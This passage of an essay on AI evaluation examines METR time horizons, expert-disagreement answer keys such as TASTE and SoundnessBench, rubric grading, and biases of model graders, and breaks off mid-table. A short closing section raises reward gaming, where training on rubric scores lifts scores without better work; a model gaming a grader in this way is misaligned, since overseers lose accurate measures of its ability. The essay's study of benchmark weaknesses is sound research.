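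METR did not comment before Witkin's article appeared. In January 2026, it published a note in which one of the time-horizon paper's main authors gave a general answer to critics (METR, 2026). The author accepted that the tasks need little context and have unusually clear goals, and that selection bias is possible because METR mostly builds tasks that models cannot yet do but might manage within a year or two. This kind of bias is hard to remove, the author argued, because developers can train models on anything a program can grade. To avoid overestimating real performance, METR would have to build gradable tasks that are more realistic than the ones developers use in training.

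The author still defended the long-run trend, arguing that moderate errors in the human times are unimportant because the tasks vary in length by a factor of roughly 10,000. A rough calculation supports this. The horizon grew from about 2 seconds for GPT-2 to about 4 hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is about 13 doublings. If the times for the longest tasks were five times too high and the shortest were correct, the true number would be about 11, and a doubling time of 7 months would become 8.5. The same sort of error matters far more over a short period. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes to Opus 4.5 there were only 2.3 doublings. If the times for five-hour tasks were too high by a factor of two relative to one-hour tasks, the doubling time over that period would be almost 80% longer than METR measured. The author similarly conceded that METR could be misjudging how much progress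 sped up in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no human times.

Some errors go the opposite way from the one Witkin describes. METR left failed human attempts out of its averages, often because people had failed for irrelevant reasons. Counting a failed six-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than six hours would increase the measured task lengths.

In the comments below the article in Transformer, a publication about AI, one reader objected that the graph must justify some change of view. Witkin replied that it justified none, because the data are too noisy to show how fast AI is improving, and other benchmarks with similar trends share many of the same faults. This reply goes too far for the long-run trend on the kind of task METR tested, because that trend would still appear even if the measurements had quite large errors. Witkin's argument is much stronger against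 precise claims about recent models, and against treating the trend as a measurement of work that METR did not sample.

### Why long, vague tasks are expensive and noisy

Longer and vaguer tasks would help, but they are the hardest to collect. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks it cannot. When a model solves many of the longest tasks, METR can no longer place a firm upper limit on its horizon. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that this happened with Claude Opus 4.6, which METR tested in February 2026. The 95% confidence interval for the model's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that the estimate was about 14.5 hours, but that adding or removing one task might have changed it to 8 or 20 hours.

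These intervals are wide because the top of the range contains so few tasks. In 2025 the best models' horizons moved through the one-to-four-hour range, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only 14 tasks of that length. When METR enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, it more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or more, to 31. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the length of the others.

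With so little data on the longest tasks, small choices in the analysis also matter more. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March 2026, some recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while earlier models' changed less. Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update added much longer tasks, but each further extension involves the same difficulties.

Human comparison runs are a large part of those costs. Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate, and doubts that many experienced programmers would accept, since they might have to leave their jobs to do it. Each task would also need more than one attempt, because people's times vary widely and some fail.

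Vague tasks also take time to grade on every attempt. *benchmarking real work* suggests spending about as much time grading a task over its lifetime as it takes to time a person on it. If each grade takes 5% of the human time, that allows about 20 grades. For a 160-hour task, each grade would take eight hours. METR normally runs a model six times on each task, so 20 grades would cover only three models. Clear failures are quicker to grade than borderline cases, but borderline cases become more common as models approach the required standard.

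Detecting an improvement can take a lot of data even when every grade is correct. In the earlier example, success on checkable tasks rose from 90% to 98%, while success on the others rose from 30% to 35%. Suppose a researcher gives each model a separate random sample of tasks, with one attempt at each, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. The researcher would need about 130 checkable tasks per model, but about 1,400 of the others. Giving both models the same tasks would reduce these numbers, but slow progress would still be much harder to detect. A small set of vague tasks could therefore show no clear change over a year in which models had improved.

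### Collecting fuzzy tasks from real work

*benchmarking real work* proposes to cut these costs by collecting tasks from work that engineers are doing anyway. Before starting, an engineer saves a copy of the project and writes a rough statement of what the work should achieve. Once the engineer has finished, an AI model uses the solution to expand the statement into a full brief and to draft conditions for an automated judge, which the engineer can check. Another model then attempts the task from the saved copy. Either the automated judge grades the result, or the engineer decides whether it could have replaced their own work. The engineer should be able to decide quickly, having just solved the problem.

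This would bring into benchmarks many tasks that nobody would have designed for them. The weak point is the step where the rough statement of the problem is expanded into a full brief. At the hospital, the rough statement might be "make booking less frustrating", and the engineer's most valuable contribution might be discovering that patients were giving up at the login page. A full brief written afterwards would probably mention the login page, and the model would then only have to repair it. Giving the model the rough statement would leave that discovery for it to make, but the engineer might then have to grade a reasonable solution to a different problem. Engineers may also favour solutions that resemble their own.

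According to the proposal, some work, such as writing strategy documents or doing exploratory research, will remain too hard to grade. The proposal suggests testing those skills indirectly through larger tasks with a clear final goal. A model that must reach an ambitious research result within a budget has to set priorities, even if nobody grades those priorities. But the final result depends on many abilities, so a failure would not show whether the model chose badly or carried out a good choice badly. A model that can run thousands of experiments might also succeed with little judgement.

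### Recording more than human time

Time horizons rest on the assumption that the human time for a task captures most of what makes it difficult for a model. The messiness results show that a clear two-hour task and a vague one are not equally hard, so choosing only clear tasks can distort the estimate. Human time is also an uneven scale of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost steadily outside that range. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

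One response is to record several features of each task besides human time, such as how hard the task is to grade, what a client would pay for the result, the total cost when people and AI work together, and how much guidance a person had to give. Researchers could then check which features predict success and look for groups of tasks where models do much better or worse than predicted. If models kept failing at tasks with unclear goals, for example, researchers would know to collect more tasks of that kind.

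Some plausible features of a task predict little about whether a model will succeed at it. SWE-Lancer is an OpenAI benchmark built from real freelance programming jobs, each with the price a client paid. METR's January note reports that price did not correlate with a model's success rate, though one might expect expensive jobs to be harder. The note's author did not know why there was no correlation.

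Cost is more promising when it covers the whole process. Experienced programmers increasingly dislike doing long tasks without AI, and a measure that adds their AI spending to the cost of their time lets them work as usual. It can also cover work shared among several people. METR has tried a related measure, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which a person and a model would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the model is cheaper. The Decoder reports that estimates for six models on the NanoGPT speedrun ranged from $0 to $3,300. But this calculation needs a precise measure of improvement, which is available for a speedrun but not for a strategy document. The price of AI work also falls over time, so a forecaster would need to separate better performance from cheaper computing.

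A portfolio is harder to interpret than a single number. Most people can estimate how much of a job consists of tasks that take longer than a day, but few could estimate how much consists of day-long tasks that also have unclear goals, are hard to check and require frequent consultation. Without such estimates, a forecaster cannot tell whether a benchmark contains these tasks in the right proportion.

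## Finding a correct answer when experts disagree

A task that calls for judgement still needs an answer key. To decide which of two proposals the funder should support with money for only one, a test-maker could ask experts, wait to see how such projects turn out, or look up what a real committee decided. But experts follow fashions, outcomes depend partly on luck, and committees work in a hurry. A model can therefore score well by learning the quirks of the answer key instead of good judgement.

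### Asking experts

Employers have tested people's judgement against expert opinion for decades. A situational judgement test describes a problem at work, such as a colleague who keeps missing deadlines, and offers several responses for the candidate to choose from or rate. Test-makers usually ask experienced staff about real incidents that someone handled especially well or badly, and turn these into questions. A panel of experts then rates how effective each response would be. These ratings become the answer key, and test-makers generally drop questions the experts disagree on. A less common method, empirical keying, gives credit for the responses that better-performing employees choose.

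Scores on situational judgment tests predict job performance modestly. *Situational Judgment Tests, Response Instructions, and Validity* (McDaniel, Hartman and colleagues, 2007) combined 118 results covering about 24,800 people. The average correlation with job performance was 0.20, or 0.26 after a correction for unreliable performance ratings. At 0.26, the higher scorer of two random candidates would perform better about 58% of the time. The tests improved predictions very little for employers who already had candidates' cognitive ability and personality scores.

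It is also unclear how much these tests depend on reading a situation well. In *How "Situational" Is Judgment in Situational Judgment Tests?*, Krumm, Lievens and colleagues (2015) removed the descriptions of the situations and left only the possible responses. This made no significant difference to how people did on between 43% and 71% of the questions. Many candidates could apparently recognise behaviour that employers approve of without knowing what had happened. Researchers should run the same check on AI benchmarks by hiding the information that the judgement supposedly depends on and seeing whether scores fall.

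### Waiting for outcomes

Forecasting has the clearest answer key of this kind, because events determine the answers. A forecaster gives a probability p that something will happen, and the outcome o is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average of (p − o)² over many questions, and lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always right scores 0.

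The rule rewards honest probabilities. If the true chance of the event is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is smallest when p equals q. The second term is luck, and it is often much larger. So although each outcome is objective, it carries little information about the judgement behind a forecast. When the true chance is 70%, a perfectly informed forecaster scores 0.21 on average, and one who answers 60% scores 0.22. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need both forecasters' answers to about 660 independent questions of this kind.

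Research rarely has outcomes as clear as an election result, so test-makers use substitutes for a correct answer. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) uses citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations. It ranks 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models by their citations over the following 15 months. Models read a summary of each paper's main idea and chose between the two papers in each pair, and the researchers converted those choices into a ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted the real ranking badly, and longer summaries hardly helped. The study has no human comparison, so it doesn't show whether the models were worse than researchers or the task was close to impossible. Mahajan and colleagues also suspect that citations are a flawed proxy.

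Citations mainly measure attention, which depends on the size of the field and the fame of the authors as well as the quality of the idea. Replication tests whether a finding holds up when another team repeats the study. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable Publications Are Cited More Than Replicable Ones*, found that papers in leading psychology, economics and general science journals were cited more if they had failed to replicate. A test-maker who graded answers by citations would therefore mark some wrong that they would mark right if they used replication. But replication doesn't show whether a finding is important, since trivial findings can also be true.

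In AI research, experiments can sometimes settle a disagreement between experts. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether human experts and language models could predict which of two published ideas had performed better on a set of benchmarks. For ideas about language processing, the experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 trained for the task and able to look up papers was right 64.4% of the time. If experts cannot predict such results, an answer key based on their preferences may reflect what interests them more than what works.

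### Copying what institutions decided

Journals and conferences record thousands of judgements a year, so their decisions are a readily available source of ground truth, but they are inconsistent. In 2021 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent 882 submissions to two separate committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that the committees disagreed about 23% of the papers, and that each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree about 63% of the time, because both would reject most of them, so the observed 77% agreement is only about 14 percentage points above chance. If judges were instead choosing between two proposals, they would agree half the time by chance, so 77% agreement would be stronger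 evidence of a shared standard.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, tracked papers from an earlier version of this experiment. Reviewers' quality scores did not correlate with later citations among accepted papers, but they did among rejected papers. Reviewers may therefore be better at identifying weak papers than at picking out the best ones, which is a problem if a benchmark is meant to measure the latter.

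In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) narrowed the question to whether a study's methods are sound. From 35,209 submissions to another machine-learning conference, ICLR, they selected 1,099 whose reviewers were fairly confident and broadly agreed on whether the work was sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan, leaving out the results. Twelve models then judged whether the plan could test the hypothesis.

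On average, the models approved 92% of the sound proposals but also 74% of the unsound ones. When the prompt told them to reject anything that was not clearly strong, they approved 20% of the unsound proposals and only 36% of the sound ones. Accuracy, averaged across the two groups, was 59% with the first prompt and 58% with the second, where guessing would give 50%. The stricter prompt made the models harsher but no better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. The models could still detect severe flaws in method. When the researchers inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

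The conference reviewers had read whole papers, including results that the models were not given. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the plans from the same text the models received, with one researcher per plan. The study's percentages imply that these judges agreed with 191 of the 208 "unsound" labels but only 69 of the 119 "sound" ones. Good results may have made some plans look sounder to the reviewers than they were, or the extraction may have lost important details. The models approved about 65% of the unsound plans under either set of labels, so they were too lenient whichever set is correct.

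Gong, Li and Zhou used institutional records, in this case journals' publication decisions, to train models as well as to test them. Their test asks which of four quality tiers a management research pitch belongs to, so guessing gives 25%. Eleven leading models averaged 31%, panels of editors and editorial board members reached 42% by majority vote, and the best specially trained model reached 59%. This is good evidence that publication records contain a pattern models can learn. It is weaker evidence that the trained model has better judgement than the editors, because the answer key is based on where papers appeared, which depends partly on how well the researchers carried out the work and where they chose to submit it.

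Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a model on about 700,000 pairs of papers, one highly cited and one not. Matching each pair by field and date removed two sources of bias in citation counts but left others, such as the authors' fame. They then used this model's judgments as the reward for training another model to propose ideas. Using a proxy as a reward is riskier than using it as a test, because training will also reinforce any trick that raises the score without improving the idea.

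### How TASTE got researchers to agree

Baig and colleagues built TASTE on expert opinion, and their work shows how hard it is to get a consistent answer key that way. They started with 93 proposals that researchers wrote for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, and the team settled on 45 questions, some of which they wrote themselves. The model then generated 80 proposals for each question. Several rounds of mostly automatic selection cut these to three per question, or 135 in total.

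Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience rated the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1, for a typical idea from a language model, to 5, for an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. They also rated their confidence in their scores for each question as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed their disagreements for about 12 minutes per question before revising their scores. Baig and colleagues could therefore compare each researcher's preferences with those of two people who had not been in the same discussion.

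| Researcher's confidence | Agreement with the other pair before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All levels | 53% | 49% |

The first scores agreed 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, but agreement reached 68% among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after talking. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, so the conversations seem to have done more than cancel out random errors. The 68% comes from only about 60 comparisons, however, and has a margin of error of roughly 12 points.

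To get more pairs, Baig and colleagues also compared proposals written for different questions, using one researcher's scores for both. They kept a pair if that researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. This produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. After the team limited each proposal to ten appearances, 92 pairs remained, drawn from 50 proposals.

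Often no other researcher had rated both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues simulated a second opinion. For each proposal they drew a score from someone outside the original discussion, then checked whether the two scores favoured the same proposal as the label. The scores matched the label 77% of the time, excluding seven pairs where they tied. A more conventional estimate, using only the 50 pairs where another researcher had rated both proposals, was 83%. On the 52 pairs that exclude the four most common proposals, the estimate was about 70%. Estimates of human agreement therefore range from about 70% to 83%, depending on the method and the choice of pairs. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so the benchmark depends heavily on that person's taste.

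### What the models got right and wrong

The main version of the test asked each model to predict what a particular researcher had preferred. Fable 5 came first of the 19 models at 60%, and the others scored between 41% and 59%. When the prompt asked for the model's own opinion instead, Fable 5 stayed at 60% but Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, so a small change in the prompt changed which model came first.

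As a group, the scores look very much like guessing. They average 52%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points. If all 19 models had tossed a coin for every pair, we would expect an average of 50%, a standard deviation of 5.2 points and a top score of about 60%. This comparison is rough because the models are not independent, but it means that Fable 5's first place is weak evidence of skill.

The effect of reasoning effort is somewhat better evidence. Fable 5 scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% at maximum effort. When it rated proposals one at a time, it improved from 46% to 58%. No other model improved with effort in both formats. Both results use the same 92 pairs, though, so the second only partly confirms the first.

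Some of the models' mistakes followed a pattern. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed the least consistent model's stated probability by an average of 25 percentage points, and Fable 5's by 4. The models also gave too much weight to the question that had prompted the proposals. The instructions told both researchers and models to judge an idea on its merits, not on how well it answered the question. Yet when both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' written explanations rested mainly on how well the proposals answered it. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five models on these pairs by an average of 17 points, but with only 18 such pairs, that is about three more correct answers per model.

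Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel, more important and more tractable. Researchers tended to prefer the proposals that models rated as more novel, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.51, but novelty had little to do with which proposals the models themselves preferred. The models could apparently recognise a quality that researchers valued but gave it almost no weight, so the disagreement may come from different priorities rather than ignorance about research.

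Newer models do not seem to do better. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that once a shortcut is removed, scores decline over time, especially for OpenAI's models, and eventually fall below chance.

A model that knew nothing about research would score about 50%. If a model reliably scores lower, it must be detecting something that researchers care about and preferring the opposite. With 92 pairs, a score below about 40% is unlikely to come from guessing. There were already signs of this reversal in August. On the 52 pairs without the four most common proposals, the 19 models averaged about 44%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 27%, too low to be plausibly due to chance. Zvi suggests that models and researchers may have different research philosophies. If so, the falling scores are not evidence that newer models are worse at judging research, but they do mean that a safety team could not use these models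 in place of its own researchers.

### What filtering for agreement discards

Filtering the labels is worthwhile because unfiltered ones can be hard to interpret. In a separate exercise, Baig and colleagues asked researchers to compare human-written proposals with AI-written ones, without discussion or confidence ratings. Each kind won about half the time, but the researchers also agreed with one another only about half the time. The unfiltered labels therefore could not show whether the proposals were equally good or the judging was close to random.

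However, only 18 of 285 comparisons between proposals for the same question, and about 135 of 8,500 comparisons across questions, had both strong confidence and a two-point gap. In most of the pairs that passed these filters, a researcher thought one proposal was clearly good and the other clearly weak. A real funder can usually dismiss the clearly weak proposals quickly and then spends most of the time on a shortlist of similarly good ones. A model could score perfectly on TASTE and still be no help in choosing from that shortlist.

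Filtering also treats all disagreements alike. Baig and colleagues used Fable 5 to sort 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by main cause. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone did not know about earlier work. A test-maker should want to remove those errors. But 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, and 21% from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. These are disagreements about research judgement, and the filters remove them too if they make researchers hesitant or bring their scores closer together.

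Discarding labels with low agreement may work worst for unusual ideas. Suppose one researcher scores a proposal 5 because she sees a use for it that nobody else has noticed, and three colleagues score it 2. Her label can enter the benchmark if she is confident enough, but her colleagues' scores will count as evidence that it is wrong. If the test-maker then discards labels with low agreement, the benchmark will lose the cases where one person judged better than the rest of the field, along with the more common cases where that person was mistaken.

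One alternative is to keep the disputed pairs and ask the model what share of experts would prefer each proposal. The benchmark could then use the Brier rule to score the model's answer against the experts' actual choices, which would give it credit for predicting that experts would disagree. This would need larger panels than TASTE had, because if 75% of all researchers would prefer proposal A, a random panel of four would split three to one in its favour only 42% of the time. The method would also measure knowledge of what experts think, which helps predict a committee's decision but doesn't show whether the majority is right.

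### Correcting for noisy labels

If some of the labels are wrong, a model's score understates how often it is right. Suppose that every pair has a correct answer and that two judges each find it with probability r, making their errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

A = r² + (1 − r)²

An agreement rate of 77% gives an r of about 87%. Now suppose that a model is right with probability m, and that its errors are also independent of the judges'. It matches a label with probability

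S = mr + (1 − m)(1 − r)

If a model's score S is 60% and the share of correct labels r is 87%, the model's true accuracy m is about 64%. A model that was always right would score only 87%, because the other 13% of labels would be wrong. A model could therefore score higher than the human figure of 77%.

One result from TASTE fits this calculation. On 63 pairs, most of the outside opinions agreed with the label, so nearly all of those labels should be correct if the assumptions hold. Fable 5 scored 64% on these pairs. But the margin of error for 63 pairs is about 12 points, and TASTE departs from the assumptions in several ways.

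The calculation assumes the two judges are equally accurate, but the labels in TASTE come from researchers with strong confidence, while the second opinions come from researchers with any level of confidence. This difference has little effect on the result. If the labels were always right, the model's accuracy would be 60%. If the second opinions were always right, 23% of the labels would be wrong and the model's accuracy would be about 69%. Any other division of the errors gives a figure in between.

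Shared errors matter much more. The ten researchers came from two neighbouring communities, the MATS fellowship and the Constellation research centre, and probably shared some beliefs about which approaches are promising. Suppose a shared mistake led all of them to the same wrong answer on a fifth of the pairs. For overall agreement to be 77%, each would have to be right on about 83% of the remaining pairs, which is only 66% of all pairs. A model without the shared mistake would be marked wrong on those pairs for answering correctly. No statistic computed from the researchers' agreement could reveal this problem, so detecting it would require later outcomes or experts from a different community.

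Some pairs may also have no correct answer. If two researchers disagree because one cares more about novelty, neither has made an error, and r has no clear meaning for that pair. The 64% is best read as a rough correction for carelessness and bad luck in the labels, not as a measurement of how often Fable 5 is right about research.

### How many comparisons a test needs

Random error limits TASTE at least as much as wrong labels do. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n independent pairs is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. Fable 5's score of 60% on 92 pairs therefore has a standard error of about 5.1 points and a 95% margin of error of about ±10 points, so its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The actual uncertainty is larger because the pairs are not all independent. The same proposal can appear in ten pairs, and one odd rating could affect all ten.

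Comparing two models takes far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true scores of 60% and 65% at the 5% significance level, a researcher who gave each model its own sample would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,500 pairs per model

Testing both models on the same pairs reduces the number of pairs needed, because some of the luck cancels out. If exactly one of the two models was right on 30% of the pairs, about 930 shared pairs would be enough. Noisy labels increase the number needed. With r at 87%, a true difference of five points in accuracy appears as only 3.7 points in score, and the 1,500 pairs needed rise to about 2,700.

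These numbers are hard to reach because the ratings take so much expert time. In Baig and colleagues' study, each researcher spent about half an hour on a question, including the discussion, so four researchers needed about 90 hours to cover 45 questions. This produced 92 usable pairs, or roughly one per hour of work. Combining proposals from different questions can produce many more pairs from the same ratings, but those pairs reuse the same opinions and so add less information than independent pairs would. At that rate, 1,500 independent pairs would take one researcher most of a working year, and the result would still describe the taste of a single research community.

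## Grading open-ended work

In TASTE, a model only chooses between two proposals, so a program can compare its choice with the label. Most skilled work produces something longer, such as a budget, a legal memo or a reply to a worried patient, and someone has to judge how good it is. The most expensive method is to have experts compare it with another piece of work. A person can instead score it against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The cheapest method is to have another AI model do the comparison or the scoring.

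### Comparison by experts

GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and the average task takes an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and ranked unlabelled work by professionals and models. A model's score is the percentage of comparisons in which its work beats or ties with the professional's.

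The experts can take account of anything they notice, so nobody has to define quality in advance, and the score combines several qualities. Claude Opus 4.1 came first with 47.6%. It was especially good at document layout and GPT-5 at accuracy, so a client who cared only about correct figures might have preferred GPT-5. A prompt telling GPT-5 to check its work, including the layout, raised its win rate by five percentage points.

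Each comparison took over an hour on average, and each model needed nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 in total. If every comparison took a separate hour, testing one model would take an expert about a year of full-time work. Even then, the standard error on 47.6% is between 1.1 and 3.4 points, depending on how closely the nine comparisons on each task agree. The score is also for a 2025 model, several generations behind current models.

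The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Ignoring ties, the earlier formula for noisy labels implies that each expert was right about 82% of the time. The comparisons were also not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

### Points against a rubric

Suppose someone writes to a medical chatbot: "My father is 78 and takes a blood thinner. He fell this morning and hit his head, but he says he's fine. What should I do?" A doctor could judge whether the reply is good advice, and a rubric replaces that judgement with several smaller ones.

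| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says he should go to hospital today even if he feels well | +5 |
| Explains that blood thinners make bleeding inside the skull more likely | +4 |
| Lists warning signs such as vomiting and confusion | +3 |
| Tells him to stop his blood thinner without asking a doctor | −4 |

A reply's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the 12 positive points available. Graders are more likely to agree on whether a reply lists warning signs than on whether it gives good advice.

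A reply that meets all three positive criteria, avoids the negative one, and suggests aspirin if his head aches would score 100%, even though aspirin also makes bleeding more likely. A two-sentence reply that sends him to hospital and explains the risk of bleeding is much better advice, but it would score only 75%. The rubric's author could add a criterion about aspirin, but the next reply might make a different mistake, such as suggesting that he drive himself to hospital. Similarly, software can pass every test and still be something a project's maintainers would reject.

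HealthBench, also from OpenAI, applies this method to 5,000 health conversations. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese benchmark, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. HealthBench lets strengths in one part of an answer make up for failures in another. ClinConsensus gives no credit to an answer that meets too few criteria, so a model can't build up a score from many weak answers.

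A newer version, HealthBench Professional, uses 525 conversations that physicians wrote while testing an assistant for clinicians. Physicians' answers scored 43.7, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and the same model inside OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The models may have given better advice, or physicians may have left out points that the rubric rewards but the reader did not need. The scores don't show which explanation is right.

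Models with high rubric scores can still make serious mistakes. In *NPCBench* (2026), a benchmark on a cancer of the upper throat, GPT-5.1 had the highest rubric score for medical consultations, but 14.6% of its answers contained major errors, according to the grading model.

Rubrics can also be very long. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each paper's rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of that paper's authors. Together the rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail items arranged in trees. Items are weighted by importance, and each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it. The best model of early 2025 scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people with doctorates in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1.

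A rubric makes each grading decision easier, but Starace and colleagues found that a human expert could still need tens of hours to grade one attempt.

### How well models grade

A test-maker can replace the human grader with a model, which receives the task, the work and usually the rubric, and judges whether the work meets each criterion. The model can also compare two pieces of work, as the experts do in GDPval. OpenAI trained a model to do this, and *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used three small off-the-shelf models to check how consistent such verdicts are. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) rechecked HealthBench's official grader, GPT-4.1, on 3,000 decisions that physicians had also made.

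| Benchmark | Graders compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Two experts | 71% |
| GDPval | OpenAI's trained grader and an expert | 66% |
| GDPval | Small models with one another | 72–77% |
| *NPCBench* | GPT-OSS-120B and physicians | 81% in a targeted audit, 71% in an expanded one |
| HealthBench | GPT-4.1 and physicians | F1 of 0.71 |
| PaperBench | o3-mini and human experts | F1 of 0.83 |

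The F1 score combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that are correct with the share of met criteria that the grader identifies. These studies average it with the equivalent score for "not met" verdicts. A perfect grader scores 1, and random guessing scored 0.49 on PaperBench.

Model grading saves a great deal of money. Grading a PaperBench attempt with o3-mini cost about $66. GPT-4o mini cost $8, but its F1 score was 0.59, not far above guessing.

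Small differences in agreement can hide larger differences in accuracy. If experts on GDPval are right 82% of the time and errors are independent, they agree with one another about 71% of the time, and a grader that agrees with them 66% of the time is right about 75% of the time. A five-point difference in agreement then corresponds to a difference of about seven points in accuracy. The small models agreed with one another slightly more often than the experts did, but they may share mistakes.

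### What sways a model grader

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) measured how irrelevant changes affect a grader's choice between two answers. They tested two models from 2024 and five from 2026. To separate bias from random inconsistency, they subtracted the share of verdicts that changed when they sent the same prompt twice.

The order of the two answers affected older model judges much more than newer ones. Swapping the answers changed 37% and 21% of the older models' verdicts beyond chance, but at most 6% of the newer models'. This improvement may not extend to every kind of judging, since order still affected some models' choices in TASTE. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) also found order effects in models that judge text and images together.

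The effect of answer length on model graders has partly reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, while all five newer models in Lukassen and colleagues' study penalised them, sometimes enough to choose the worse answer. Some models in MM-JudgeBias still strongly favoured longer answers, so a length correction that suits one grader may make another less accurate.

Tone and padding still affect which answer a model chooses. When both answers to a factual question were correct but one was clearer, the five newer models chose the clearer one 94% to 98% of the time. This fell to between 77% and 84% after the researchers padded one answer or rewrote it in an emotional tone. The closest test of a confident style added invented citations, which the newer models tended to count against an answer. Some of what the study counts as bias may be reasonable, since the citations were fake and padding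 makes an answer worse to read.

Models also tend to give their own output higher marks. This is hard to interpret because a model's own text may be better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes research that addresses this with tasks whose answers can be checked. If a model rates its own wrong answer above another model's right one, quality cannot be the reason. The same paper cites evidence that models favour others that behave similarly, so a grader from a different company may not fully solve the problem. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that telling the grader an answer's source can also bias its verdict.

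Order bias has the most reliable correction, which is to ask for a verdict in both orders and average the results. This removes the bias by construction. When Lukassen and colleagues tried it on eight cheaper models that return probabilities instead of written verdicts, accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. Telling these models to ignore the order had not been enough to remove the bias.

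Hiding authors' names removes the effect of labels, although style may still identify the author. Length penalties are riskier. *MDIA* (2026), which tested a diagnostic system on HealthBench Professional, found that guidance about length raised scores under one grader and lowered them under the other. It recommends checking any length correction against clinicians' judgements, because a longer medical answer can be more useful.

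Using several graders helps when their mistakes differ. But in Lukassen and colleagues' study, the cheaper models and the newer text-generating models made mistakes on largely the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95. A majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the graders make, so a test-maker still needs people to grade a sample.

### When the rubric becomes the target

Model graders also let developers train models on open-ended work by using the rubric score as the reward in reinforcement learning. This training raises the scores but may not improve the quality of the work.

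There is good evidence that such training improves results on new questions. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (KMed Team, NAVER, 2026) describes training Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT partly on simulated consultations. Another model wrote the first set of rubrics, and Gemma-4-31B-IT wrote the later ones. The team tested the trained model on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics and a different model did the grading. The table shows scores with step-by-step reasoning switched on. HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, and MedXpertQA is a multiple-choice exam.

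| Model | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
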